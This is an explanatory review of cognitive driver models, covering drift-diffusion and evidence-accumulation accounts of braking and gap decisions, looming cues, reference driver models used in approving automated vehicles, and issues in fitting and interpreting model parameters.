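# Cognitive models of driver behaviour: evidence accumulation, nonlinear risk utilities and limited attention

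## What a cognitive driver model is

A cognitive driver model is a computer model of a person at the wheel whose parts stand for mental processes, such as noticing a hazard or deciding to brake. Given a traffic situation, such as a car ahead starting to slow, the model predicts what a driver will do and when, usually as a spread of likely response times. Researchers in psychology, human factors and traffic engineering build these models, often by adapting theories that psychologists first tested on simple laboratory tasks. Over the past decade, traffic researchers have become more interested in evidence accumulation models, in which noisy evidence adds up over time and a response starts when the total reaches a set level. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications since 2014 that apply these models to drivers and pedestrians.

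### What the models are for

One use of these models is to predict a driver's reaction early enough to help. In a car that can drive itself part of the time, the person must sometimes resume control, which researchers call a takeover. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, model the first seconds after a takeover so that the vehicle can correct steering or pedal inputs that seem dangerous.

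Developers of automated vehicles also need simulated human drivers, because they test their software in virtual traffic and the test is only as good as the behaviour of the other cars. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular simulators move those cars by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. A replayed car keeps to its recorded path whatever the vehicle under test does, so it will not brake when that vehicle pulls out in front of it.

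Driver models carry the most legal weight when they are used to judge automated vehicles. A regulator has to decide which crashes a vehicle should have avoided, and one way is to ask whether a competent human driver would have avoided them. The simulated human in this comparison is called a behavioural reference model. United Nations Regulation 157, on the approval of automated driving systems, came into force in 2021 and includes two driver models. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a publication of the European Commission's research centre, describes how these models separate preventable from unpreventable motorway scenarios. UN News (2026) reported on a newer UN regulation that requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

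Waymo, the driverless taxi operator, has its own reference models. Its NIEON model represents a non-impaired driver who is looking at the conflict. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), NIEON's response time is a linear function of the time over which the conflict builds up. Waymo adjusts the strictness of the test by shifting the line's intercept, which is similar to choosing a quicker or slower percentile of the human population. It uses a quicker benchmark for conflicts with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, than for conflicts with other vehicles. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), which also simulates how a driver revises beliefs about other people's intentions and then chooses to brake, swerve or do both (Waymo, 2026). ReD is based on active inference, a framework in which an agent acts to reduce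 expected surprise under its beliefs about the world.

### Four ways to model a driver

The simplest driver model reacts after a fixed delay. One of the two models in Regulation 157 works this way, and *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how it responds when a car cuts in from the next lane. The simulated driver perceives the cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 s to judge the risk, and starts braking 0.75 s later. The driver brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if less than 2 s remain before impact at present speeds. During the total delay of 1.15 s, a car that drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s covers about 0.6 m, while one that swerves at 1.5 m/s covers 1.7 m, nearly its own width. Human drivers tend to respond faster when a conflict develops faster, and a constant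 delay leaves this out.

A car-following formula describes continuous control in place of a single reaction. The Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used one, gives the driver's acceleration at each instant as

a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g/s)²], where g = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and g the gap the driver wants. The desired gap consists of a standstill distance s₀, the speed multiplied by a preferred following time T, and a term that grows with the closing speed Δv. The constants a and b are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking. The formula takes little computation and its parameters are easy to interpret, but the modelled driver responds immediately to every change in the gap and never looks away. Rahmani and colleagues credit models of this type with capturing important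 aggregate traffic patterns but find them weak at reproducing how much individuals differ.

A neural network can learn driving from recordings without a formula for behaviour. In behaviour cloning, the most common form, the network trains on pairs of a situation and the action a human took in it, and its weights are adjusted until its own actions differ as little as possible, on average, from the human ones. This can be very accurate with plenty of data, but data are scarce for the moments that matter most to safety. Sun and colleagues cite one network that classified the intention, timing and quality of takeovers with 83 to 96 per cent accuracy. They also cite a study, limited to the first three seconds, that reached an F1-score of only 64 per cent in telling good control from bad. The F1-score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100 per cent is perfect.

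A cognitive model has few parameters, like the car-following formula, and each one represents something in the driver's mind. Sun and colleagues' takeover model has four. Two set how imprecisely the driver perceives distance, one sets how strongly the driver avoids fast-approaching objects, and one sets the lag between intending an action and carrying it out. A neural network, trained by trial and error in a simulator, then produces the steering and pedal inputs under those limits, so the kinds of model overlap. Psychological content does not guarantee better predictions. Bontje and colleagues found that accumulation models predicted some outcomes better than other kinds of model did, but predicted others only as well or worse.

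Four ideas recur in the cognitive models. Evidence accumulation concerns when a driver brakes or commits to a gap. In its most used version, the drift-diffusion model, a single running total of evidence moves at an average rate plus random noise. Nonlinear utility concerns choices under risk, such as whether a faster journey is worth an overtaking manoeuvre. It usually follows prospect theory, in which people count outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight and distort probabilities. Satisficing means accepting the first option that is good enough, and it suits the uneventful stretches in which drivers let the car wander a little within its lane. Limited attention concerns what the driver looks at and notices. Many models of it assume resource rationality, the principle that people make the best use of limited time, attention and computation.

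### Headway, time-to-collision and looming

Most of these models take as input a few quantities that describe how close a conflict is. Time headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's own speed. Time-to-collision is that distance divided by the closing speed, which gives the time until impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds. A driver travelling at 25 m/s, 40 m behind a car doing 15 m/s, has a time headway of 1.6 s and a time-to-collision of 4 s. If the car ahead were doing 25 m/s, the headway would still be 1.6 s, but the gap would stay constant and there would be no finite time-to-collision. Where paths cross, as at a junction, models use time-to-arrival, the time an approaching vehicle needs to reach the crossing point.

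Drivers do not see distances and speeds as numbers. They see an image that grows, and this growth is looming. A car of width W at distance d fills a visual angle of about W/d radians. For a car 1.8 m wide and 40 m ahead, that is 1.8/40, or 0.045 rad, a little over two and a half degrees. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about Wv/d², which at 10 m/s comes to 18/1600, or roughly 0.011 rad/s. Dividing the rate of growth by the angle gives inverse tau:

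(Wv/d²) / (W/d) = v/d = 0.25 per second.

One divided by 0.25 gives a time-to-collision of 4 s. The width cancels out, so a lorry 2.5 m wide at the same distance gives the same ratio, although its image is larger and expands faster. A driver could therefore sense how much time is left without knowing the size, distance or speed of the vehicle ahead.

The same approach at three distances, for the 1.8 m car closing at 10 m/s, looks like this:

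| Distance | Image size | Expansion rate | Inverse tau | Time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0.0225 rad | 0.003 rad/s | 0.125 per s | 8 s |
| 40 m | 0.045 rad | 0.011 rad/s | 0.25 per s | 4 s |
| 20 m | 0.09 rad | 0.045 rad/s | 0.5 per s | 2 s |

Each halving of the distance doubles the size of the image and quadruples its rate of expansion, so the signal stays weak for a long time and then rises steeply. Modellers differ on whether to base the driver's decision on expansion rate or inverse tau. Inverse tau is also misleading when speeds are changing. If the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and starts braking at 5 m/s² when it is 40 m away, the collision comes after about 2.5 s, although inverse tau at the start of braking still corresponds to 4 s.

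### Simulator and naturalistic data

Most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments, mainly in driving or pedestrian simulators. In the publications that Bontje and colleagues reviewed, samples ranged from 8 to 130 participants. The main advantage of an experiment is control over when the decision begins. In one left-turn study, the oncoming car appeared at the instant the driver stopped at the line, so the researchers knew exactly when evidence became available. On a real road, the other car has been in view for some time, and an analyst has to infer the starting moment, which can change the response times and everything calculated from them. Experimenters can also separate cues that normally arrive together, such as brake lights and looming. However, simulators are less realistic because participants know that no one can get hurt.

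Naturalistic driving data come from people making their ordinary trips in cars fitted with instruments. The largest source in this literature is SHRP2, an American programme that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in six regions over two years with cameras, radar and vehicle sensors. Its data include real emergencies, which no laboratory can stage, but few of them are relevant to any one research question. Olleja and colleagues began with 685 cut-in events, only three of them crashes, and ended with 38 near-crashes that were clear enough to reconstruct and in which the driver had responded by braking.

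The choice of events and drivers also affects the results. SHRP2 finds most of its critical events through signs such as hard braking, so it may miss cases where a driver saw the trouble early and eased off, or never noticed it and came to no harm. Of its volunteers, 51 per cent were under 35, compared with 32 per cent of licensed drivers in the United States. Olleja and colleagues suspect that their sample drives somewhat less safely than a competent and careful driver would, which matters a good deal if the sample is used to define such a driver.

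### Fitting and testing

Fitting a model means searching for the parameter values that bring its predictions closest to the recorded behaviour. For response times, this usually means finding the values that make the observed times most probable, or that bring the whole predicted distribution close to the observed one. Some teams adjust the values by hand. A model with more parameters nearly always fits the same data better, so researchers compare versions using criteria that penalise each extra parameter. The largest accumulation models in traffic research have about twenty parameters.

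A stricter check is held-out testing, which means predicting data that were not used to fit the model. These may be further responses from the same experiment, a condition left out on purpose or a separate study. Only ten of the 28 publications in Bontje and colleagues' review report such a test of an accumulation model. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), part of the research behind Waymo's ReD, reports a held-out test. The researchers hand-tuned the parameters on two scenarios, a rear-end conflict and an oncoming car that strays across the road, then ran the model with the same values on a Canadian experiment in which another vehicle turns right into the driver's path.

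Fitted models should also be tested by letting them drive, because a model can match each recorded moment well and still go wrong once its own small errors change the situation it faces. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a driver model from the literature that was trained on each of 3,279 human lane changes. When placed back in the same conditions, it crashed or left the road in 41.7 per cent of cases.

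Researchers must also decide whose behaviour the parameters describe. A pooled fit estimates one set of parameters from all participants' data, while an individual fit estimates a separate set for each person. Suppose that one driver always brakes after about 0.8 s and another after about 1.6 s. A pooled fit may estimate a typical time near 1.2 s, which neither driver ever shows, and treat the consistent difference between them as random variation within a single driver. Fourteen of the 28 publications pool in this way, often because each person gave too few responses for an individual fit. A hierarchical fit estimates individual parameters but assumes that they come from a common distribution, so the other participants' data help to estimate the parameters of a person with few responses. Only one of the 28 publications reports a hierarchical fit, which gave the same patterns as the pooled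 fit.

### What "interpretable" claims

Interpretability is one of the main advantages claimed for cognitive models, especially in regulation. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists it among the important qualities of a reference driver, because the model is the standard that vehicles pass or fail. Sun and colleagues call their model's interpretability structural because each parameter corresponds to a mechanism and causally affects the steering and pedal commands, so they don't need to explain a trained network after the fact.

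In a cognitive driver model, raising the delay parameter makes the simulated driver act later by construction. That the parameter also represents a cause in real drivers is a hypothesis, and a good fit does little to settle it, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For instance, an accumulation model with a single possible response predicts identical response times whether the running total starts at 0 and triggers braking at 1, or starts at 0.2 and triggers it at 1.2. One modeller could therefore attribute a change in response times to the starting point (readiness to brake) and another to the threshold (caution), and no amount of braking data would show which was right. The model is not identifiable, meaning that different settings of its parameters predict the same data.

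Tests that go beyond the model's fit give better support for what its parameters are taken to mean. If the amount of evidence a driver requires reflects caution, asking drivers to take more care should raise that parameter and leave the others roughly unchanged. The fitted values can also be checked against a measurement not used in the fitting, such as brain activity, eye movements or the driver's own rating of confidence. Three of the 28 publications make a check of this kind.

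## How a drift-diffusion model produces a response time

In *The Drift Diffusion Model*, Krajbich (2026) traces the idea behind the model to a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test adds up the evidence from noisy data one item at a time and stops as soon as the total favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Psychologists later adopted the procedure as a theory of how people choose, and in 1978 Roger Ratcliff changed it so that it fitted human response times much better.

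Recordings from monkeys then made the model influential in neuroscience. The animals watched flickering dots and judged which way some of them were moving. As they watched, activity rose in neurons in an area that helps control eye movements, and it rose faster when more dots moved together. The activity reached about the same level each time just before the animal answered. A running total that stops at a fixed boundary would behave this way, although researchers still debate whether single neurons accumulate evidence or only large groups of them do.

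### From the first evidence to the response

*A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) divides a response time into three parts: the time to register the stimulus, the time to decide and the time to carry out the movement. The model describes only the decision in detail. It combines the other two parts into non-decision time, which is typically between 0.1 and 0.5 s in laboratory tasks. For a braking driver, non-decision time includes moving the foot from the accelerator to the brake.

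The decision begins when a running total, D, leaves its starting point, which is often zero. In each short interval dt, the total changes by

dD = v dt + σ dW.

Here v is the drift (not the speed of a car), σ sets the size of the noise, and dW is a new random number at each step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √dt. With v = 1, σ = 1 and steps of 0.01 s, the drift adds 0.01 at each step, while the noise moves the total up or down by about 0.1, so the driver can learn almost nothing from a single step. After 1 s, the drift has added 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After 4 s, these values are 4 and 2. Accumulating evidence helps because the drift's contribution grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of time.

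Accumulation stops when D first reaches a decision boundary, and the movement follows. The response time is the decision time plus the non-decision time. Because the noise varies from one occasion to the next, the same traffic situation produces a spread of response times.

### One boundary: when to brake

If the model only has to predict braking, it needs one boundary, at height a. When the total starts at zero and has a positive drift, the mean decision time is a/v, the distance to the boundary divided by the drift rate, and the variance is aσ²/v³. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives both results. With a = 1, v = 2 and σ = 1, the mean is 0.5 s and the standard deviation is about 0.35 s. Adding 0.4 s of non-decision time gives a mean response time of 0.9 s.

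The predicted times have a long tail of slow responses, as human response times do, because the mean decision time is inversely proportional to the drift. If the drift falls from 4 to 3, the mean decision time rises from 0.25 to 0.33 s, but if it falls from 2 to 1, the time rises from 0.5 to 1 s. With no drift, noise alone eventually carries the total to the boundary, but the mean time is infinite.

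In *Modeling Simple Driving Tasks with a One-Boundary Diffusion Model*, Ratcliff and Strayer (2014) fitted a model of this type to data from 34 students, who followed a simulated car at about 65 miles per hour and braked whenever it braked. The drift could vary from trial to trial. The students took 789 ms on average to press the brake. Across this task and two others, the fitted drift divided by the boundary was between 8.3 and 10 per second, so a decision took roughly a tenth of a second at the average drift. Most of the braking time was therefore non-decision time. When the signal is this obvious, a change in how drivers accumulate evidence can have little effect on the average response time.

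### Two boundaries: what to do, and when

A driver waiting to turn across oncoming traffic can go or stay. The two-boundary model places "go" at +a and "stay" at −a, and the boundary that the total reaches first determines the choice. For a start at zero, the probability of reaching the upper boundary is

P(upper) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/σ²)),

and the mean decision time is

(a/v) tanh(va/σ²).

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. When the evidence is strong or the boundaries are far apart, tanh is close to 1 and the mean time is close to the one-boundary model's a/v. Otherwise the mean time is shorter than a/v, because totals that wander down to the lower boundary stop there, whereas in the one-boundary model they would have to rise back to the upper boundary.

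Suppose the gap is safe, so that "go" is correct, and let v = σ = 1. Moving the boundaries outwards then has these effects:

| Boundary a | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 s |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 s |

This is the speed-accuracy trade-off. Each further half unit of boundary adds between 0.5 and 0.6 s to the decision time, but the gain in accuracy shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7 and then to 3. Better evidence makes the driver both faster and more accurate. If the boundary stays at 1 and the drift doubles to 2, accuracy rises to 98 per cent and the decision time falls to 0.48 s.

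Laboratory experiments in which people judged the direction of moving dots show the same difference. In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) found that a change in the boundary alone could explain the effect of instructions to be fast or accurate, while a change in drift alone could explain the effect of making the motion harder to see.

A starting point above zero represents a readiness to go before the driver has weighed the gap. With a = 1 and a start at 0.3, a driver facing a safe gap with a drift of 1 correctly goes in 94 per cent of cases instead of 88, and the mean decision time falls from 0.76 to 0.59 s. For an unsafe gap with a drift of −1, the driver wrongly goes in 23 per cent of cases instead of 12. A driver can also read the evidence itself with a bias, so that a borderline gap counts slightly in favour of going. Ratcliff and McKoon distinguish the two biases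 by their effect on response times. A shifted start changes both the fastest and the slowest responses a good deal, while a bias in the drift mainly changes the slowest.

With constant drift and a start midway between the boundaries, wrong decisions take exactly as long on average as correct ones. People rarely behave like this, and Ratcliff solved the problem in 1978 by letting the drift vary from one trial to the next. Suppose that half of a driver's decisions have a drift of 2 and half a drift of 0.5, with a = 1. The high-drift decisions take 0.48 s on average and are almost always correct. The low-drift decisions take 0.92 s on average and are wrong 27 per cent of the time. About 94 per cent of all errors come from the low-drift decisions, so the average error takes 0.90 s and the average correct decision 0.67 s. Varying the starting point instead makes errors faster than correct decisions,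 because most errors then come from trials that began close to the wrong boundary.

In traffic, researchers often cannot observe the timing of one of the two choices. A driver who decides to go presses the accelerator, but a driver who decides to wait does nothing that marks the moment of decision. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, 2022) therefore reports response times only for "go" decisions in its left-turn experiment. For "stay" decisions, the researchers could record only the choice itself.

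### Variants for moving traffic

Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the standard model only for decisions made in a single stage, with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 s. Many laboratory tasks meet these conditions, and the evidence in them stays the same throughout. On the road, the evidence changes while the driver is deciding, so modellers have altered the drift, the memory for past evidence and the boundary.

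The most common change is to make the drift depend on what the road user can perceive, such as looming or time-to-arrival. At least one model does this in 27 of the 28 publications that Bontje and colleagues reviewed. Without noise, a one-boundary model then responds when the area under the drift curve reaches a. If the drift starts at zero and rises steadily by c each second, the area after t seconds is ct²/2, so the response comes at √(2a/c). With a = 1, a slow conflict (c = 2) produces a response after 1 s, and one that develops four times as fast (c = 8) produces a response after 0.5 s. A fixed delay would be the same in both cases. A rule that triggers braking when the momentary evidence reaches 2 would also give 1 s in the slow case, but only 0.25 s in the fast one. Accumulation therefore predicts that drivers respond sooner to fast conflicts, but at a higher level of momentary evidence.

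Zgonnikov and colleagues wrote such a drift for the left turn:

drift = α (TTA + βd − θ).

TTA is the oncoming car's time-to-arrival, d is its distance, β is the weight given to distance, θ is the value of TTA + βd at which the evidence changes sign, and α converts the difference between TTA + βd and θ into drift. With illustrative values of β = 0.05 and θ = 10, and an oncoming car 120 m and 5 s away, TTA + βd starts at 11, so the evidence favours going. It falls by 2.2 every second and drops below 10 after about 0.45 s, after which the evidence favours waiting. The longer a driver hesitates over this gap, the less likely they are to take it.

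Leak makes old evidence fade. The equation becomes

dD = (v − λD) dt + σ dW,

where λ is the fraction of the total that is lost per second. The total now levels off at v/λ on average, where the losses balance the new evidence. With λ = 1 and a boundary at 1, a drift of 0.5 levels off at 0.5, so the total reaches the boundary only if noise carries it there. A drift of 2 would take it there in about 0.7 s without noise, compared with 0.5 s without leak. This is useful in driving because small changes in the gap to the car ahead would otherwise add up over a long journey until the driver braked for no good reason. At least seven of the reviewed traffic models include leak.

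A third change lets the boundary fall during the decision. Under certain assumptions, a fixed boundary gives the shortest average decision time for a chosen level of accuracy. One assumption is that all decisions are about equally difficult. Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015), in *Of monkeys and men*, describe why a falling boundary may help when difficulty varies. A total that has not reached a boundary after a long time probably reflects weak evidence, so a person may do better to accept lower accuracy and move on. A falling boundary shortens the slowest decisions and makes them less accurate. With v = σ = 1, decisions are correct 88 per cent of the time if they end when the boundary is at 1, and 73 per cent of the time if they end when it has dropped to 0.5.

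In laboratory models, the boundary usually falls with the clock. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, a recent study of parietal cortex, uses one that stays level for a while and then falls at an increasing rate. In traffic models, it usually falls with the situation, because what runs out is the gap. Zgonnikov and colleagues place the two boundaries at

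±b₀ / (1 + exp(−k(TTA − τ))),

where b₀ is the greatest height, τ is the time-to-arrival at which the boundary has dropped to half of it, and k sets how sharply it drops. With illustrative values of b₀ = 2, k = 1 and τ = 3, the boundary stands at 1.76 when the oncoming car is 5 s away, at 1 when it is 3 s away, and at 0.24 when it is 1 s away. The complete model has eight free parameters: three for the drift, three for the boundary, and the mean and spread of non-decision time.

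An urgency signal represents the same pressure while keeping the boundary fixed. The signal grows over time and is added to the evidence or multiplies it, so reaching the boundary takes less and less evidence from the scene. When the signal multiplies the evidence, it also amplifies random fluctuations late in the decision, which makes the outcome more variable.

### Why different settings fit the same responses

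The unit of evidence is arbitrary, so a researcher has to fix one parameter before estimating the others. The formulas for accuracy and mean decision time depend only on a/v and va/σ². Multiplying v, a and σ by ten changes neither ratio, nor any predicted choice or response time. Most researchers fix the noise, σ, but not all at the same value. Srivastava and colleagues give 0.1 as the usual choice, with fitted boundaries between 0.05 and 0.15, while Zgonnikov and colleagues set it to 1. A boundary of 0.1 when σ is 0.1 is equivalent to a boundary of 1 when σ is 1. Some researchers, including Myers and colleagues, measure the whole distance between the two boundaries, which is 2a in the formulas above. Readers comparing parameter values from two publications have to check both the noise value and how the boundary is measured.

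Fixing the noise can also lead to a wrong interpretation. If tiredness doubles a driver's noise and changes nothing else, a model with the noise fixed at its old value will fit the tired driver's responses perfectly with half the drift and half the boundary. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the driver was taking in weaker evidence and being less cautious.

A raised starting point can be distinguished from a lowered boundary in a two-boundary model but not in a one-boundary model. With two boundaries, shifting the starting point speeds up one response and slows the other, while moving both boundaries inwards speeds up both. Ratcliff and Strayer report that when drift varies between trials in a one-boundary model, braking times can determine only two of three quantities: the average drift, its variability and the boundary. They therefore rely on ratios such as drift divided by boundary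 and do not interpret the absolute values.

Other parameters can be separated in principle, but only with a lot of data. The braking driver, with a boundary of 1, a drift of 2 and 0.4 s of non-decision time, has a mean response time of 0.9 s and a standard deviation of 0.35 s. A boundary of 1.31, a drift of 2.19 and 0.3 s of non-decision time give the same mean and standard deviation. The second driver seems about 30 per cent more cautious, but the two response time distributions differ only in shape, mainly in the length of the slow tail. Skewness, which measures this asymmetry, is 2.1 for the first driver and 1.8 for the second. Many drivers in traffic studies contribute at most a few dozen braking responses, too few to show a difference of this size reliably.

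Drift and boundary are easier to tell apart because they affect the fastest and slowest responses differently. According to Ratcliff and McKoon, when the drift falls in a two-boundary model, the slowest tenth of responses typically shifts about four times as far as the fastest tenth, compared with about twice as far when the boundary changes. Recording only average response times loses this information.

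Falling boundaries and urgency signals can be mathematically equivalent. If a signal u(t) is added to the running total and the driver responds when the sum reaches a, the response comes when the total alone reaches a − u(t), which is a falling boundary. If the signal multiplies the running total by g(t), the equivalent boundary is a/g(t), so a multiplier that grows as 1 + t has the same effect as a boundary that drops from 1 to 0.5 after one second and to 0.33 after two. The match is no longer exact if the signal multiplies each new piece of evidence before it is added, but Boehm and colleagues judge that the two approaches' predictions are more alike than different. A better fit with a falling boundary therefore shows that something like urgency was at work, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

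Falling boundaries can also be mistaken for variable drift, since both make slow decisions less accurate. With falling boundaries, an error in estimated non-decision time also causes an error in estimated caution, because the boundary's height at the moment of decision depends on when accumulation began. Suppose the boundary drops steadily from 1 to 0.5 over the first second of accumulation, and the driver responds after 0.9 s. If all the non-decision time comes before accumulation, the evidence total reaches the boundary at 0.75 when that time is 0.4 s and at 0.65 when it is 0.2 s.

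Changing the evidence partway through a decision can distinguish some mechanisms that ordinary response times cannot. The effect of a brief burst of extra evidence on the accumulated total is permanent when the total doesn't leak, but fades before a late response when it does. Zhou, Wong-Lin and Holmes (2009) studied this with simulations and mathematical proofs in *Time-varying perturbations can distinguish among integrate-to-threshold models for perceptual decision-making*. When the evidence was strong compared with the noise, brief changes could distinguish leaky models from drift-diffusion models, but could not always distinguish constant drift from drift that changes over time.

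In the original urgency-gating model, evidence fades quickly and what remains is multiplied by elapsed time. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* identifies leak as the main difference between this model and a leaky accumulator with a falling boundary. In *The computations that support simple decision-making*, Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) compared the urgency-gating model with the drift-diffusion model on laboratory data, and the results favoured the drift-diffusion model. People's choices and response times did not fit a model in which they decide on the most recent evidence alone, and the evidence seemed to accumulate without much decay. Data from short laboratory decisions cannot establish how quickly evidence fades for a driver, who may watch a gap for many seconds before anything happens.

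## When drivers start to brake

When the car ahead slows down, the driver behind may brake within half a second or only after several seconds. Researchers have explained the timing in three ways. In the oldest account, drivers brake after a reaction time that starts when the hazard appears. In another, they brake when looming reaches a fixed strength. In the accumulation account, looming and any other evidence add up over time, and drivers brake when the total reaches a boundary.

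### Reaction time, threshold and accumulated looming

Road designers and accident investigators have long used standard reaction times. Green's much-cited 2000 review gave typical values of 0.70 to 0.75 s for events that a driver expects, 1.25 s for unexpected but common ones such as brake lights, and 1.5 s for surprises such as a car that suddenly pulls out. These values vary with how well prepared the driver is, but not with how fast the gap is closing.

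A looming threshold can mean the weakest looming a driver can see, or some stronger looming at which the driver decides to act. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, report that people waiting for looming detect it at an expansion rate of about 0.003 rad/s, whereas estimates for unexpected hazards on real roads go up to 0.02 or 0.03 rad/s. A car 1.8 m wide that closes at 10 m/s reaches 0.003 rad/s at a distance of 77 m and 0.02 rad/s at 30 m, so the choice of threshold can shift the predicted response by almost 5 s.

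The accumulation account is easiest to follow without noise. Suppose that a driver approaches a slower car at a constant closing speed and starts to take in its looming when the time-to-collision is T. After t seconds, inverse tau is 1/(T − t). Adding it up from the start gives the area under this curve, which is ln(T/(T − t)). If the driver brakes when the area reaches a level A, the time-to-collision at that moment is

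T − t = T e^(−A).

The driver therefore brakes at a fixed fraction of the starting time-to-collision, about one half when A = 0.7. If an approach starts at 8 s, the driver brakes at about 4 s, and if it starts at 4 s, the driver brakes at about 2 s. With a threshold on inverse tau, the driver brakes at the same time-to-collision in both cases. The table compares the accounts, with the delay and threshold set so that the average response time is 3 s in every row.

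| Account | Start at 8 s: brakes after | Time-to-collision left | Start at 4 s: brakes after | Time-to-collision left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay of 3 s | 3 s | 5 s | 3 s | 1 s |
| Accumulated inverse tau reaches 0.7 | 4 s | 4 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Inverse tau reaches 0.33 per second | 5 s | 3 s | 1 s | 3 s |

An experiment with only one kind of approach could not tell these drivers apart. With two kinds, the accumulator falls between the others.

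Inverse tau is the rate at which the image grows in proportion to its size, so accumulated inverse tau is the logarithm of the factor by which the image has grown. A total of 0.7 means that the image has doubled, whatever the speeds were.

This bare version has an obvious fault. A driver who notices a stationary lorry 80 s ahead would brake when it was still 40 s away. Working models therefore add a gain and an offset, in a form that Markkula (2014), in *Modeling driver control behavior in both routine and near-accident driving*, introduced for drivers:

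dD/dt = K L(t) − M + noise.

D is the running total of evidence, and L is the looming, measured as expansion rate or inverse tau. The model multiplies L by the gain K to convert it into evidence and subtracts the offset M from the total every second. D cannot fall below zero, so it stays at zero if it starts there and looming is weaker than M/K. M also represents all other evidence for and against braking, so it should be larger when a driver has no reason to expect trouble.

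With K = 1, M = 0.1 per second, A = 0.7 and no noise, the total begins to rise only when the time-to-collision drops below 10 s. The driver who noticed the lorry 80 s ahead now brakes with 2.3 s left. If the conflict starts at 8 s or 4 s, the driver brakes with 2.2 s or 1.6 s left. The offset makes the accumulator behave more like a threshold model when looming builds up slowly, but a sudden conflict still leaves the driver with less time.

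### Why a fixed reaction time fails

Experiments in which a lead vehicle brakes have produced average response times between 0.5 and 1.5 s. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a meta-analysis in which the time gap between the two vehicles when the leader began to brake explained 88 per cent of the variance between studies. If reaction time were a fixed property of the driver, it should not change with the gap.

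Markkula, Engström and colleagues looked for the same dependence in real emergencies. They collected 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes, involving cars, lorries and buses, from the SHRP2 recordings and from cameras in commercial fleets. For each event, they estimated when braking began by fitting a three-part curve to the deceleration. They timed this from the moment the driver first saw an inverse tau of 0.2 per second, which corresponds to a time-to-collision of 5 s.

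In 122 events, the driver was watching the road when looming passed this level. Drivers began braking within the next second in 80 of these events, before looming reached the level in 20, and more than a second after it did in 22. Drivers who looked back at the road when looming had already passed the level braked an average of 0.42 s after looking back, and sooner when the situation was more urgent. Few of these drivers behaved as if they had a fixed reaction time of 1.5 s from when the hazard appeared.

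A threshold of 0.2 per second summarises these averages well, but it does not explain why some attentive drivers braked seconds later than others, or why responses became faster as urgency rose beyond the threshold. Evidence accumulation can explain both. When looming is weak, evidence builds slowly, so noise strongly affects when the total reaches the boundary, and response times vary widely. The stronger the looming, the sooner the total reaches the boundary.

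The late responses also fit the idea of evidence against braking. The researchers noticed, but did not systematically test, that videos of these events often showed a car behaving unexpectedly, such as signalling to leave the motorway but then staying in the lane and stopping.

Crash databases tend to miss drivers who respond early. Markkula, Engström and colleagues accept that this probably affects their distributions but doubt that it produces the main pattern. Selection could explain why few drivers braked before 0.2 per second, but not why so many braked soon after. They also used the timing of the real emergencies to predict average response times in four simulator studies, which have no such selection, and accounted for 73 per cent of the variation.

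The researchers compared an accumulation model's predictions with the pattern in the emergencies by eye, without fitting the model, so the evidence against a fixed reaction time is much stronger than the evidence for accumulation rather than a threshold.

### Detecting that the gap is closing

Threshold and accumulator models are easiest to tell apart when the driver's only task is to notice looming. In a test-track experiment by Lamble and colleagues (1999), drivers followed a car at 20 m or 40 m. The car slowed at 0.7 m/s² without showing brake lights, and drivers pressed the brake as soon as they saw it getting closer. Drivers who started at 40 m responded at a lower expansion rate than those who started at 20 m, although a detection threshold should be the same at any distance.

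Markkula showed that an accumulator of expansion rate reproduces both values. From 40 m the expansion rate grows more slowly, so the accumulated total takes longer to reach the boundary, and the expansion rate at that point is still lower than in the faster approach. The match by itself is weak evidence, since he adjusted two parameters to fit two numbers.

A laboratory version of the experiment gave a much stricter test. *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* (Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people saw a photograph of the back of a car, sized as if it were 20 m or 40 m away. After a random wait, the image began to grow as if the car were slowing at 0.35 or 0.7 m/s², and participants pressed a key when they saw it growing. In one trial in six the image did not grow, which discouraged guessing.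 The researchers analysed data from 22 people with about 182 trials each, enough to fit models to each person separately.

People again responded at lower expansion rates when the image grew more slowly, whether because the distance was greater or the deceleration was gentler. A fixed threshold at the average rate predicted responses that were too late in the slow conditions and too early in the fast ones, the same errors as in the table above.

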